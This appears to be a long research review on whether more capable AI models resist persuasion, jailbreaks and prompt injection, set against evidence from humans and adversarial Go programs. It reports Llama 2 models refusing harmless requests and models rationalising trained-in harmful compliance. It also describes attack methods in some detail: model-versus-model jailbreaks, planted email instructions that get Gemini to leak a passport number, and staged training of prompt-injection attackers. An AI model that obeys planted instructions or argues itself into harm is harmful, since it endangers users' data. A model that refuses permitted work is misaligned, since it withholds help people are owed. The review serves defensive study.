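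In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another, and tested some with reasoning both on and off. Weaker models abandoned correct answers more often. Turning on the target's reasoning lowered the persuader's success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. The quality of the persuader's reasoning mattered little. In one comparison, adding the reasoning raised the persuader's success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%, but adding meaningless filler of the same length raised it to 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 70.9%.

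A model that never changes its answer would do perfectly on such a test, but it would also reject every valid correction. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, therefore argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. These are some of their results for knowledge questions after three rounds of persuasion:

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
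|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% | 34.2 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 96.4% | 25.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2.1 points |

Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer almost every time it was challenged, so its near-perfect record of accepting corrections doesn't show good judgement. GPT-4o changed its answers less often and was better at telling good advice from bad. On safety questions, however, the main difference between GPT-4o and the less capable GPT-4o mini was that GPT-4o was less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. It abandoned 12% of its right answers and accepted 26% of corrections, while GPT-4o mini abandoned 24% and accepted 64%.

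Tan and colleagues also found a small sign that comprehension can make a target easier to mislead. Misleading arguments that cited evidence worked 40.9% of the time against the two OpenAI models, while just repeating the answer worked 32.2% of the time. Against seven smaller open models, citing evidence worked slightly less often than repetition (74.0% compared with 76.0%). But the OpenAI models were misled far less often overall.

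Other studies disagree about how a model's size affects its resistance to persuasion. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared four Qwen models from one family and found that the 7-billion-parameter model shifted its beliefs most, while the 14-billion-parameter model hardly shifted. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that small models complied almost completely, but larger size did not guarantee resistance. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), where models marked other models' work, persuasive wording swayed Llama 3.1 70B more often than the 8B version. It also swayed GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini, whereas GPT-4o mini was the more easily swayed of the two on Tan and colleagues' knowledge questions.

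*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models by challenging each of their correct answers eight times, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagreed. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest accuracy before the challenges (94.9%). It wavered at least once on 52% of the correct answers that were challenged, compared with 5% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

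In the published figures for the nine models, accuracy before the challenges has a correlation of about −.65 with accuracy under pressure (95% interval roughly −.9 to 0). This is weak evidence that more capable models are easier to persuade. The correlation falls to about −.5 without Claude 4.5, and starting accuracy on these questions is a poor measure of capability, since GPT-5.2 had the lowest. Differences in developers' training are at least as likely to explain the correlation.

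### Justified updating and giving way

A model that changes its answer may be behaving sensibly. Suppose it is choosing between A and B and is 90% sure of A (odds of 9 to 1). A source that is right 80% of the time then says B. The odds on A should fall by a factor of four, to 9 to 4, or 69%, so the model should keep its answer. If it starts only 60% sure of A, the same message should lower its confidence to 27%, and it should switch to B. A more capable model that is rightly more confident should therefore change its answers less often, even if it weighs evidence no better than a weaker one. *BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to compare how far a model's beliefs move with how far they should, given the model's own estimates.

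*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) varied how credible the source of a suggestion was. Half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's unsupported suggestion 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 98% of the time. For the more capable Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but the source's credibility also had little effect on its answers. Some of that firmness may be justified if it had better reasons for its answers, though half of the questions were ones it had initially got wrong.

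The models do not seem to have followed users' false beliefs just to please them, since they did so about as often when only a private grader would see the answer. Prompts that warned against deferring to users made the models defer less, but also made them less responsive to reliable sources. The two effects were closely correlated (.87 among the four commercial models), so a developer who measures only how often a model gives way could mistake general unresponsiveness for robustness.

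### Do models rationalise?

None of these results shows whether a model that gives in has reasoned itself into the wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested this by challenging Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on and off. On general-knowledge questions, the model abandoned 30.1% of its correct answers without reasoning and 12.0% with it. On a harder set, reasoning lowered the rate from 37.1% to 17.5%.

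In about half of the cases where the reasoning model gave in to the user, its reasoning had still reached the right answer. For example, it correctly answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. When the user replied "Are you sure?", it worked through the question again, reached the same conclusion and then gave a different answer. Such cases were not rationalisation, because the model had not adjusted its reasoning to fit the answer it gave.

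On the general-knowledge questions, the model sometimes abandoned an initially correct answer when challenged, and its written reasoning did not reach the right conclusion either. This happened to about 26% of initially correct answers with extended reasoning off and about 6% with it on. The drop is strong evidence that longer reasoning does not usually make a model argue itself into mistakes, at least for this model and for challenges that contain no new evidence.

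Models can learn to rationalise, though. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the others, they rewarded it for preferring safe or risky options, or immediate or delayed payoffs. They then gave the trained models written principles that required the opposite, and asked them to reason through those principles before answering.

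As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and their reasoning became more strained. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would lead people to fight racism. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rose during training in all five settings. One of the two researchers independently rated 50 examples and came within a point of Gemini's score on 46 of them. Models trained to prefer safe options and models trained to prefer risky ones both produced reasons for doing what training had rewarded, so the effect did not depend on which preference was trained.

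Howe and Carroll's design made rationalisation more likely. Outside the harmful-request setting, they asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which invites it to defend that answer. When they only told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. They also tested only one size of model, so the experiment cannot show whether a more capable model would rationalise more.

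*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for political motivated reasoning, using material from four studies of how Americans form opinions on policies such as oil drilling and tax cuts. Some versions of the material encouraged readers to be even-handed, while others appealed to party loyalty or stressed how divided the parties were. The models' answers did not closely follow the human pattern. Across 22 combinations of model and study, rank correlations with people's average responses ranged from −.26 to .53, and only three were statistically significant. In the other 18 combinations, the models gave too few usable answers. A model without a party also has no loyalty to appeal to, so we can infer little from this result about models that do have a stake in the conclusion.

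A political persona can give a model such a stake. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dash and colleagues as evidence that personas with traits such as political affiliation bias models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models with a neutral persona generally did not strongly endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, while partisan personas made their endorsements more polarised. But a model with a partisan persona has been told to act as a partisan, so its biased answers may only show that it follows that instruction well.

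None of these experiments tested whether skill amplifies bias in models. That would require giving models of different capability the same preference and measuring how differently each treats welcome and unwelcome evidence. The results are closer to the weaker finding in humans that reasoning does not reliably remove bias. Longer reasoning mostly helped Qwen3-32B resist pressure when it had no incentive to favour a particular answer, but Howe and Carroll's models had already learned which answer was rewarded and used their reasoning to defend it.

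## Does it take a more capable attacker to exploit a capable target?

Most of the experiments so far compared targets rather than attackers. The attacker's ability also matters to the argument from humans, because capable AI could remain exploitable, but only by a few. If an attacker has to be at least as capable as the target, people will gradually lose the ability to manipulate AI models, and most of the danger will come from other AI. But if a weak attacker can succeed by finding a single flaw, greater capability protects a model much less.

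### Models attacking models

Panfilov and colleagues studied the capability gap, the attacker's capability minus the target's. They had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Many of the attacking models would have refused to take part, so the researchers first removed their safety training, which changed their MMLU-Pro scores by at most 4 percentage points.

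The attackers used four published methods that imitate human testers, with tactics such as role play, emotional appeals and a gradual approach over several messages. Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, making up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues kept only the result of the most successful method.

More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rate rose almost linearly with their benchmark score (a rank correlation above .84). More capable targets were also harder to jailbreak. The best result any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score rose to 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that.

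To turn this into a forecast, the researchers converted both benchmark scores and success rates into log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A model that answers 89.8% of questions correctly has odds of 0.898 / 0.102, or 8.8, and log-odds of 2.18. On this scale, an improvement from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for more than four times as much as one from 0.20 to 0.30, although both are 10 percentage points. The gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's, and the typical target followed this line:

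log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker would score 0.898 on the benchmark. The formula then gives these success rates against increasingly capable targets:

| Target's score | Gap | Log-odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 0.898 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | −2.12 | 11% |
| 0.98 | −1.72 | −3.76 | 2% |

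An attacker who is only as capable as the target therefore succeeds less than a third of the time, and must be clearly more capable to succeed more than half the time.

The same formula implies that a target can become less safe without changing. Suppose a company releases a model that scores 0.80 when the best available attacker scores 0.62. The predicted attack success rate is 9%. If somebody later publishes an open model that scores 0.90, and attackers remove its safety training, the predicted rate against the old model rises to 65%. So even if capability alone protected models as the formula describes, it would protect them only from attackers less capable than they are.

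### How far to trust the forecast

The study assumed the human score and did not measure how well people attack. Human testers also do things that the four methods do not, such as reusing a successful trick on the next request. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that better methods remained effective across wider capability gaps. Attackers who invented a better method could therefore exceed the forecast without being more capable in general.

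The forecast also assumes that a gain in the target's score hurts the attacker exactly as much as an equal gain in the attacker's score would help, and the data support this step less well than the rest. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, so the slope of 1.73 comes from comparing different attackers on the same target, while the forecast compares different targets facing the same attacker. There is some evidence for the assumption, because a curve fitted to models from the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted the results for leading commercial models that the researchers had left out of the fit. But the commercial models may also have had much more safety training, so the target's half of the formula, which matters more for this argument, lacks the fairly clean comparison that supports the attacker's half.

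The choice of scale matters even more. Panfilov and colleagues also tried defining the gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, which fitted the data slightly better (explaining 66% of the variation on average, compared with 64% for log-odds). They preferred log-odds because they expected it to work better for future models near the top of the benchmark. On the ratio scale, a human at 0.898 is barely behind a target at 0.98. If the two versions match at equal capability and have the same slope for models that score around 0.50, the ratio version predicts that the human would succeed about 25% of the time instead of 2%. Most of the predicted decline therefore comes from an assumption about a range of scores in which the study had no attackers.

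The Italian study of three Claude models suggests that success rates have not fallen steadily with each new model so far.

The three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3 model did not fit the curve. They resisted attacks much better than their low scores would predict, even when the attacker was far more capable. The researchers suspect that safety training explains this. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests too, and the small Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. These exceptions support the premise that specific defences protect a target, although some of that protection came from refusing too much.

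A single benchmark is a crude measure of skill at attacking. Scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, predicted an attacker's success better than scores in mathematics or physics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that successful attackers may draw on psychological insight, as human con artists do. The difference is only suggestive, because models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, and answering questions about psychology is a different skill from persuading people. Some weak attackers were also counted as failing because they could not write their attack in the required format.

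### Beating KataGo without playing good Go

The best-known case of a weak attacker beating a far more capable target comes from the game of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. It can also search possible continuations before each move, and with a few thousand search steps it plays much better than any human.

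The attacking program, or adversary, began with no knowledge of Go and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could show KataGo's network any position and see how the network would respond, but it had no access to the weights. It first played early published versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary needed only 20 processor-days of computing. It tricked KataGo into ending the game early by passing while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search before moving. The researchers then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

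The researchers repeated the attack against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 2,200 processor-days, 14% of what KataGo's training had used. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move.

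KataGo became harder to beat as it was given more search, but only slowly. With ten million search steps per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. Increasing its search more than 2,000-fold had reduced the adversary's win rate by about a quarter. Giving the adversary more than a few hundred steps did not help it, so it was evidently not winning by searching further ahead.

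The adversary wasn't winning by general skill either, because it lost to human amateurs. Rating systems for chess and Go usually place all players on one scale and calculate the odds of winning from the difference in rating, much as Panfilov and colleagues do with benchmark scores. On such a scale, a program that loses to amateurs should have almost no chance against one that beats professionals. The adversary's results show that a single scale can give a completely wrong prediction for a particular pair of players.

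The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the flaw was not unique to KataGo. People could exploit it far more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same trick against several leading programs.

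### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after another 1,155 processor-days of training, it won 47% of its games with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

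| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
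| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps. The 91% came from an entirely new trick. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from capturing in return. KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids, so it did not lack relevant knowledge.

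In the second defence, an adversary and a defender took turns improving. The final defender reliably beat the adversaries from every earlier round, but lost to new ones trained with 5% to 26% as much computing power. All the new adversaries again exploited rings, using variations that people find subtle and no harder to handle. A beginner can learn to avoid the attack from a short explanation, but the program had to learn each variation almost separately.

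The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use. These networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a strong program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it and 2.5% to the original adversary, which had never played a transformer-based program. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a mixture of the two network types, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never come across the positions it misunderstands.

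The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defender searched briefly but only 4% when it searched for 4,096 steps, a setting at which the original KataGo had lost almost every game. The adversary's training had also stopped making progress. Defending against any one known attack took few resources. But none of the three defences protected a program from someone willing to train a new attacker.

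### Outwitting a target and searching for a flaw

The results for language models and Go programs seem to conflict, but the attackers worked differently. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, the attacker had 25 attempts to persuade the target and no lasting training on the results. It had to devise a convincing approach from what it already knew about language and people, so its general ability limited how well it could do. The Go adversary played huge numbers of games, and training strengthened whatever worked, so it did not need to understand KataGo. It needed to find only one flaw and could be bad at every other part of the game.

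This kind of search needs many attempts, a target that doesn't change and a clear signal of success. KataGo met all three conditions because anyone could run a copy. It is harder to search for weaknesses in a model that stays on its developer's servers, but attackers could search an open model and then try what they find on a closed one. The adversary's few wins against other Go programs suggest that this could sometimes work.

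Ability still matters when an attacker finds flaws by searching. Machine-learning specialists built the Go adversary using KataGo's own training methods and thousands of processor-days. Designing the search took ability, but once it had found the flaw, a person could learn to exploit it from game records. A more capable AI might design better searches, so ability and search could also reinforce each other.

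Panfilov and colleagues recognised that their formula might fail if someone could train a weak model into a strong attacker, though they noted that attackers trained on one target had often done poorly against newer ones. More recent evidence suggests this is a real problem for the formula. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters to write prompt injections against AI agents. When they trained it directly against two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. When they trained it in stages against increasingly robust models, it succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

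Part of the test used the same kind of task as the training, but the attacker also succeeded against Terra in 45.0% and 31.7% of cases on two kinds of task it had not trained on. It succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a newer model it had never attacked. The attacker's general capability had presumably changed little, so the capability gap cannot explain the rise from zero.

Yin and colleagues did not test the formula, which describes jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Their results also show that a large capability gap can protect the target, because a search cannot begin until the attacker succeeds at least occasionally. Weaker targets can provide those first successes, as early versions of KataGo did for the Go adversary. But the stages had to be close enough together. When Yin and colleagues left out one stage, the success rate against Terra fell from 45.0% to 1.6%.

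OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red in a similar way, by having it compete against models that were learning to resist it. According to OpenAI, this took as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its successful attacks did not always work on other models, because it had learned to study each opponent and adapt to it. How well a flaw found in one model can be used against another seems to vary a great deal, and closed models are safer when flaws found in other models don't work on them.

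### Are manipulative people more intelligent?

If outwitting someone takes general ability, we might expect manipulative people to be unusually intelligent. Psychologists have studied this through three personality traits called the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate others, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness.

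O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, combined 48 samples with 10,313 people to compare two hypotheses. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, intelligent people are more inclined to exploit others because they can do so with fewer consequences for themselves. According to the other, less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they cannot succeed by respectable means. The data supported neither hypothesis. The average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) ranged from −.05 to .03, and none was statistically significant.

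There could be links in particular groups that don't show up in the averages. Machiavellianism correlated slightly positively with intelligence among students (.08) and slightly negatively among other people (−.04), but O'Boyle and colleagues had too few studies to be confident about such differences.

A larger review, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), covered 143 studies and also found no meaningful relationship, apart from slightly lower intelligence among people with the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy. The correlations ranged from −.06 to .08, according to Clearer Thinking, a website about decision-making. Most of the review's results concerned psychopathy, with only 15 each for Machiavellianism and narcissism. However, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a newer meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that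 did link Machiavellianism to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Manipulative people do not seem to be especially good at reading others either. *Cold hearts and dark minds* combined studies of cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel. People high in Machiavellianism tended to have slightly less of it (a correlation of −.09), and people high in psychopathy clearly less (−.23). This is some evidence against the suggestion that psychological insight makes someone a good attacker.

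However, all of these studies measured how inclined people are to manipulate others, not how often they succeed. Michels notes that researchers often assume, with little evidence, that the two go together. O'Boyle and colleagues also excluded prisoners, which would have removed any jailed fraudsters. The evidence contradicts only the idea that intelligence makes people try to manipulate others, so the most successful manipulators could still be highly intelligent.

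## Does greater capability raise the payoff from defensive training?

Under the argument from humans, capable AI can become robust if somebody works on it, but capability might still determine how much that work achieves. If the same defensive training protected a capable model far better than a weak one, developers would need less of it as their models improved. Howe and colleagues tested this by giving the same kind of training to different sizes of the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers from their comparison of undefended models.

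### Training classifiers against attacks

The researchers trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion. In each round of defensive training, they attacked the current version of the model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 correctly labelled examples, some from the pool and the rest unaltered.

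Attacked texts made up at most 80% of the training mixture, and the selection favoured recent attacks and those that were hardest for the model. The attacking program searched for longer in later rounds, because a partly trained model could resist attacks of the original strength.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

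The training also took little computing power. On the spam task, attacks that each used 0.0001% of the computing power of the model's original training had worked about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of that amount, about as much as attacking ten messages, they worked less than 10% of the time.

### What a larger model gains

Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach the same robustness. They still used more computing power in total, because each example takes more to generate and learn from. A model with 12 times as many parameters uses roughly 12 times as much computing power per example, so it would use less in total only if it needed less than a twelfth as many examples.

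Whether larger models have an advantage therefore depends on whether computing power or examples of attacks are scarce. A program can produce attacks in bulk, so computing power is the main limit. But when people write the attacks by hand, examples are scarce, and *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) calls the advantage of larger models then "profound".

Larger models that started out more robust stayed ahead during training, but their lead did not grow. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time against a small model and 60% against a large one, and training cuts the odds of success tenfold for both. The rates fall to 47% and 13%, so the large model is still well ahead even though both improved by the same factor. This suggests that larger models need fewer examples partly because they start closer to the goal, not only because they learn more from each example.

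Model size helped more clearly when the attack changed slightly. After the models had learned to resist attack strings at the end of a text, the researchers inserted the string 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly as training went on or stopped improving. When the string came at the front, the training did not reliably protect models of any size, though the researchers ran this test only once per model.

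When the attack changed in a different way between training and testing, smaller models benefited more from the training. Howe and colleagues trained models against random strings, then tested them with the stronger attack, which searches for strings that work. The training cut the attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. The researchers suspect that small models gain a lot from learning something simple, such as to expect odd text at the end, which larger models need less. But in 2024 the same group had reported that only larger models benefited from training on random strings, so it is still unclear whether size helps a model generalise from weak attacks to strong ones.

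### The balance between attack and defence

Attackers can also spend more, so a defender needs to know whether extra training raises the attacker's costs fast enough. For each model size, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this amount rises with the computing power spent on adversarial training. They plotted both on logarithmic scales, where a straight line corresponds to

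A = k × D^s

Here A is the attacker's computing power per message, D is the defender's computing power for adversarial training, s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. If s were 1, doubling D would double A, so neither side would gain an advantage if both doubled their computing power.

At every size studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by a factor of only 2^0.5, or 1.41. An attacker who also doubled their computing power would then have 41% more than they needed for a 2% success rate, so they would succeed more often than before.

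Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour. If the defender in this example also moved to a larger model that raised k by 50%, A would rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.41, or 2.12, and an attacker who only doubled their compute would fall behind. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually have the advantage if models keep growing and this trend continues.

That condition is quite uncertain, because the biggest model in the experiments had 11.6 billion parameters and nobody knows whether the line keeps shifting at the size of today's leading models. The forecast also assumes that attackers use methods similar to those used in training. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack was of a new kind.

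Some of the extra resources an attacker needs may also go to running a larger model, which is weak evidence of how well that model resists attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a search using the model's weights needed 20 times as much computing power to jailbreak Qwen2.5 7B on half of the requests as to jailbreak the 0.5-billion version. But each step of that search takes about 14 times as much computing power on the larger model, which accounts for most of the increase. For an attack that used ready-made templates and needed much less computing power, the increase was only 2.8-fold, and the templates still worked on 94% of requests within ten attempts.

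Attackers can sometimes avoid running the target during the search by developing their attack on another model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried such attacks on Qwen3 8B, 15% worked. Attackers can reduce the computation even more by reusing an attack. In the classifier experiments, the program had to build a new string for every text, whereas a real attacker may find one message that works on thousands of users and so run the search only once.

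### Adversarial training on leading models

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied reusable attacks of this kind on Google's Gemini models. The attacker plants instructions in an email or calendar invitation, hoping that Gemini will read them and send the attacker private information. Finding a message that was highly successful against an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

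Google DeepMind had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. According to Shi and colleagues, the models became much more capable, but their robustness did not improve as much, and some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack. The team therefore added adversarial training for Gemini 2.5. They generated thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a response that did what the user asked and ignored the planted instructions. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

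They then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against each model. TAP and Actor Critic produce attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces seemingly random text. The table shows how often the best attack from each method obtained a user's passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
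| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. The improvement carried over to the calendar tool, but it was much greater against random-looking text than against fluent instructions. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably made the training less effective against attacks in ordinary language. But the two models differ in both capability and training, so comparing them cannot separate the effects.

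A collection of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness if they had tested it with only those attacks.

In the hardest case, a simple warning lowered the attack's success rate more than the training did. When the team followed the calendar invitation with a message telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate fell to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. So the warning helped the older model almost as much as the newer one. It would also hinder users who want to share such information, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works less well against more complicated attacks.

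OpenAI reports good results from similar training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to give the right priority to conflicting instructions from developers, users and tools, while a program kept generating new attacks on it. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so failures fell by nearly two thirds. The model lost little capability, and Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss in Gemini. These results are evidence against the worry, based on image classifiers, that robustness always reduces ordinary performance.

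Safety training can also strengthen a model against one attack and weaken it against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had received extra safety training. An attacking model that reworded its requests succeeded 98% of the time against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. But the search that uses the model's weights succeeded 67% of the time against the safety-trained version, up from 36% against the original.

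Attackers who adapt to a defence can often defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including three that trained models on earlier attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The study assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so its results show that these defences can fail but not how much harder they make an attack.

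None of these studies tested the same adversarial training on leading models of different capability. They show that targeted training can help a capable model, but not whether it would have helped a weaker one less.

### Corrections and training in people

Stanovich's work suggests that defences should work better for more capable people, because ability helps most when instructions tell people what to set aside. A correction is one such instruction, since it tells people which information to ignore.

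De keersmaecker and Roets (2017), in *‘Fake news’*, tested how 390 people adjusted an opinion after learning that it was based on false information. According to Scientific American, participants read something damaging about a fictitious person, rated that person's character, and then learned that the information was false. Most people adjusted their opinion, but those with lower cognitive ability adjusted it less. According to PsyPost (2017), abler people ended up with opinions similar to those of participants who had never seen the false information. The researchers also controlled for open-mindedness and authoritarianism.

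This supports the idea that ability makes a correction more effective, though it is one experiment with one kind of story. The correction was explicit, and participants had no reason to prefer the false version. The result might be different if the story were about a politician they already disliked, since ability does little to reduce myside bias.

General training against bias can work too. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues ran two experiments in which people either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played an hour-long computer game with practice and personal feedback. The biases included anchoring, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support one's existing view) and the bias blind spot.

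| Training | Reduction in bias immediately | Reduction after two or three months |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

In the first experiment, players also became less prone to forms of confirmation bias that the game had not covered. Adversarial training similarly carried over to slightly different attacks.

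Immediately after that training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising and naming biases than people who had played the game (69 points out of 100, compared with 59), yet their own bias had fallen less. Practice with feedback apparently helped beyond knowledge alone. But every participant received some training, so part of the overall improvement could come from taking similar tests repeatedly. The experiments compared the game with the video, not more able people with less able people, so they do not show whether ability increases the benefit.

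Short training has also helped people forecast real events. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. However, nobody was trying to deceive these forecasters or the players of Morewedge's game.

### Training against phishing

The largest of these human studies, and the closest to a real attack, is much less encouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health sent over eight months in 2023 to 19,789 employees, from doctors and nurses to IT and administrative staff. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Anyone who clicked a link saw a training page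 or, in the control group, an error message.

Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an account problem, but 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Mandatory annual security training had no detectable effect, since people who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had finished it long before.

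By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The published figures imply an average failure rate of about 13% per email and about 7.5 emails per person. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The actual 56% is not far below that, so the failures were spread widely among the staff, not concentrated in a small gullible group.

The training achieved so little partly because people hardly looked at it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who started the same kind of training but did not finish it. This may reflect learning, but people who choose to finish may also be more careful to begin with. Employees who completed several non-interactive sessions became more likely to fail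 with each one.

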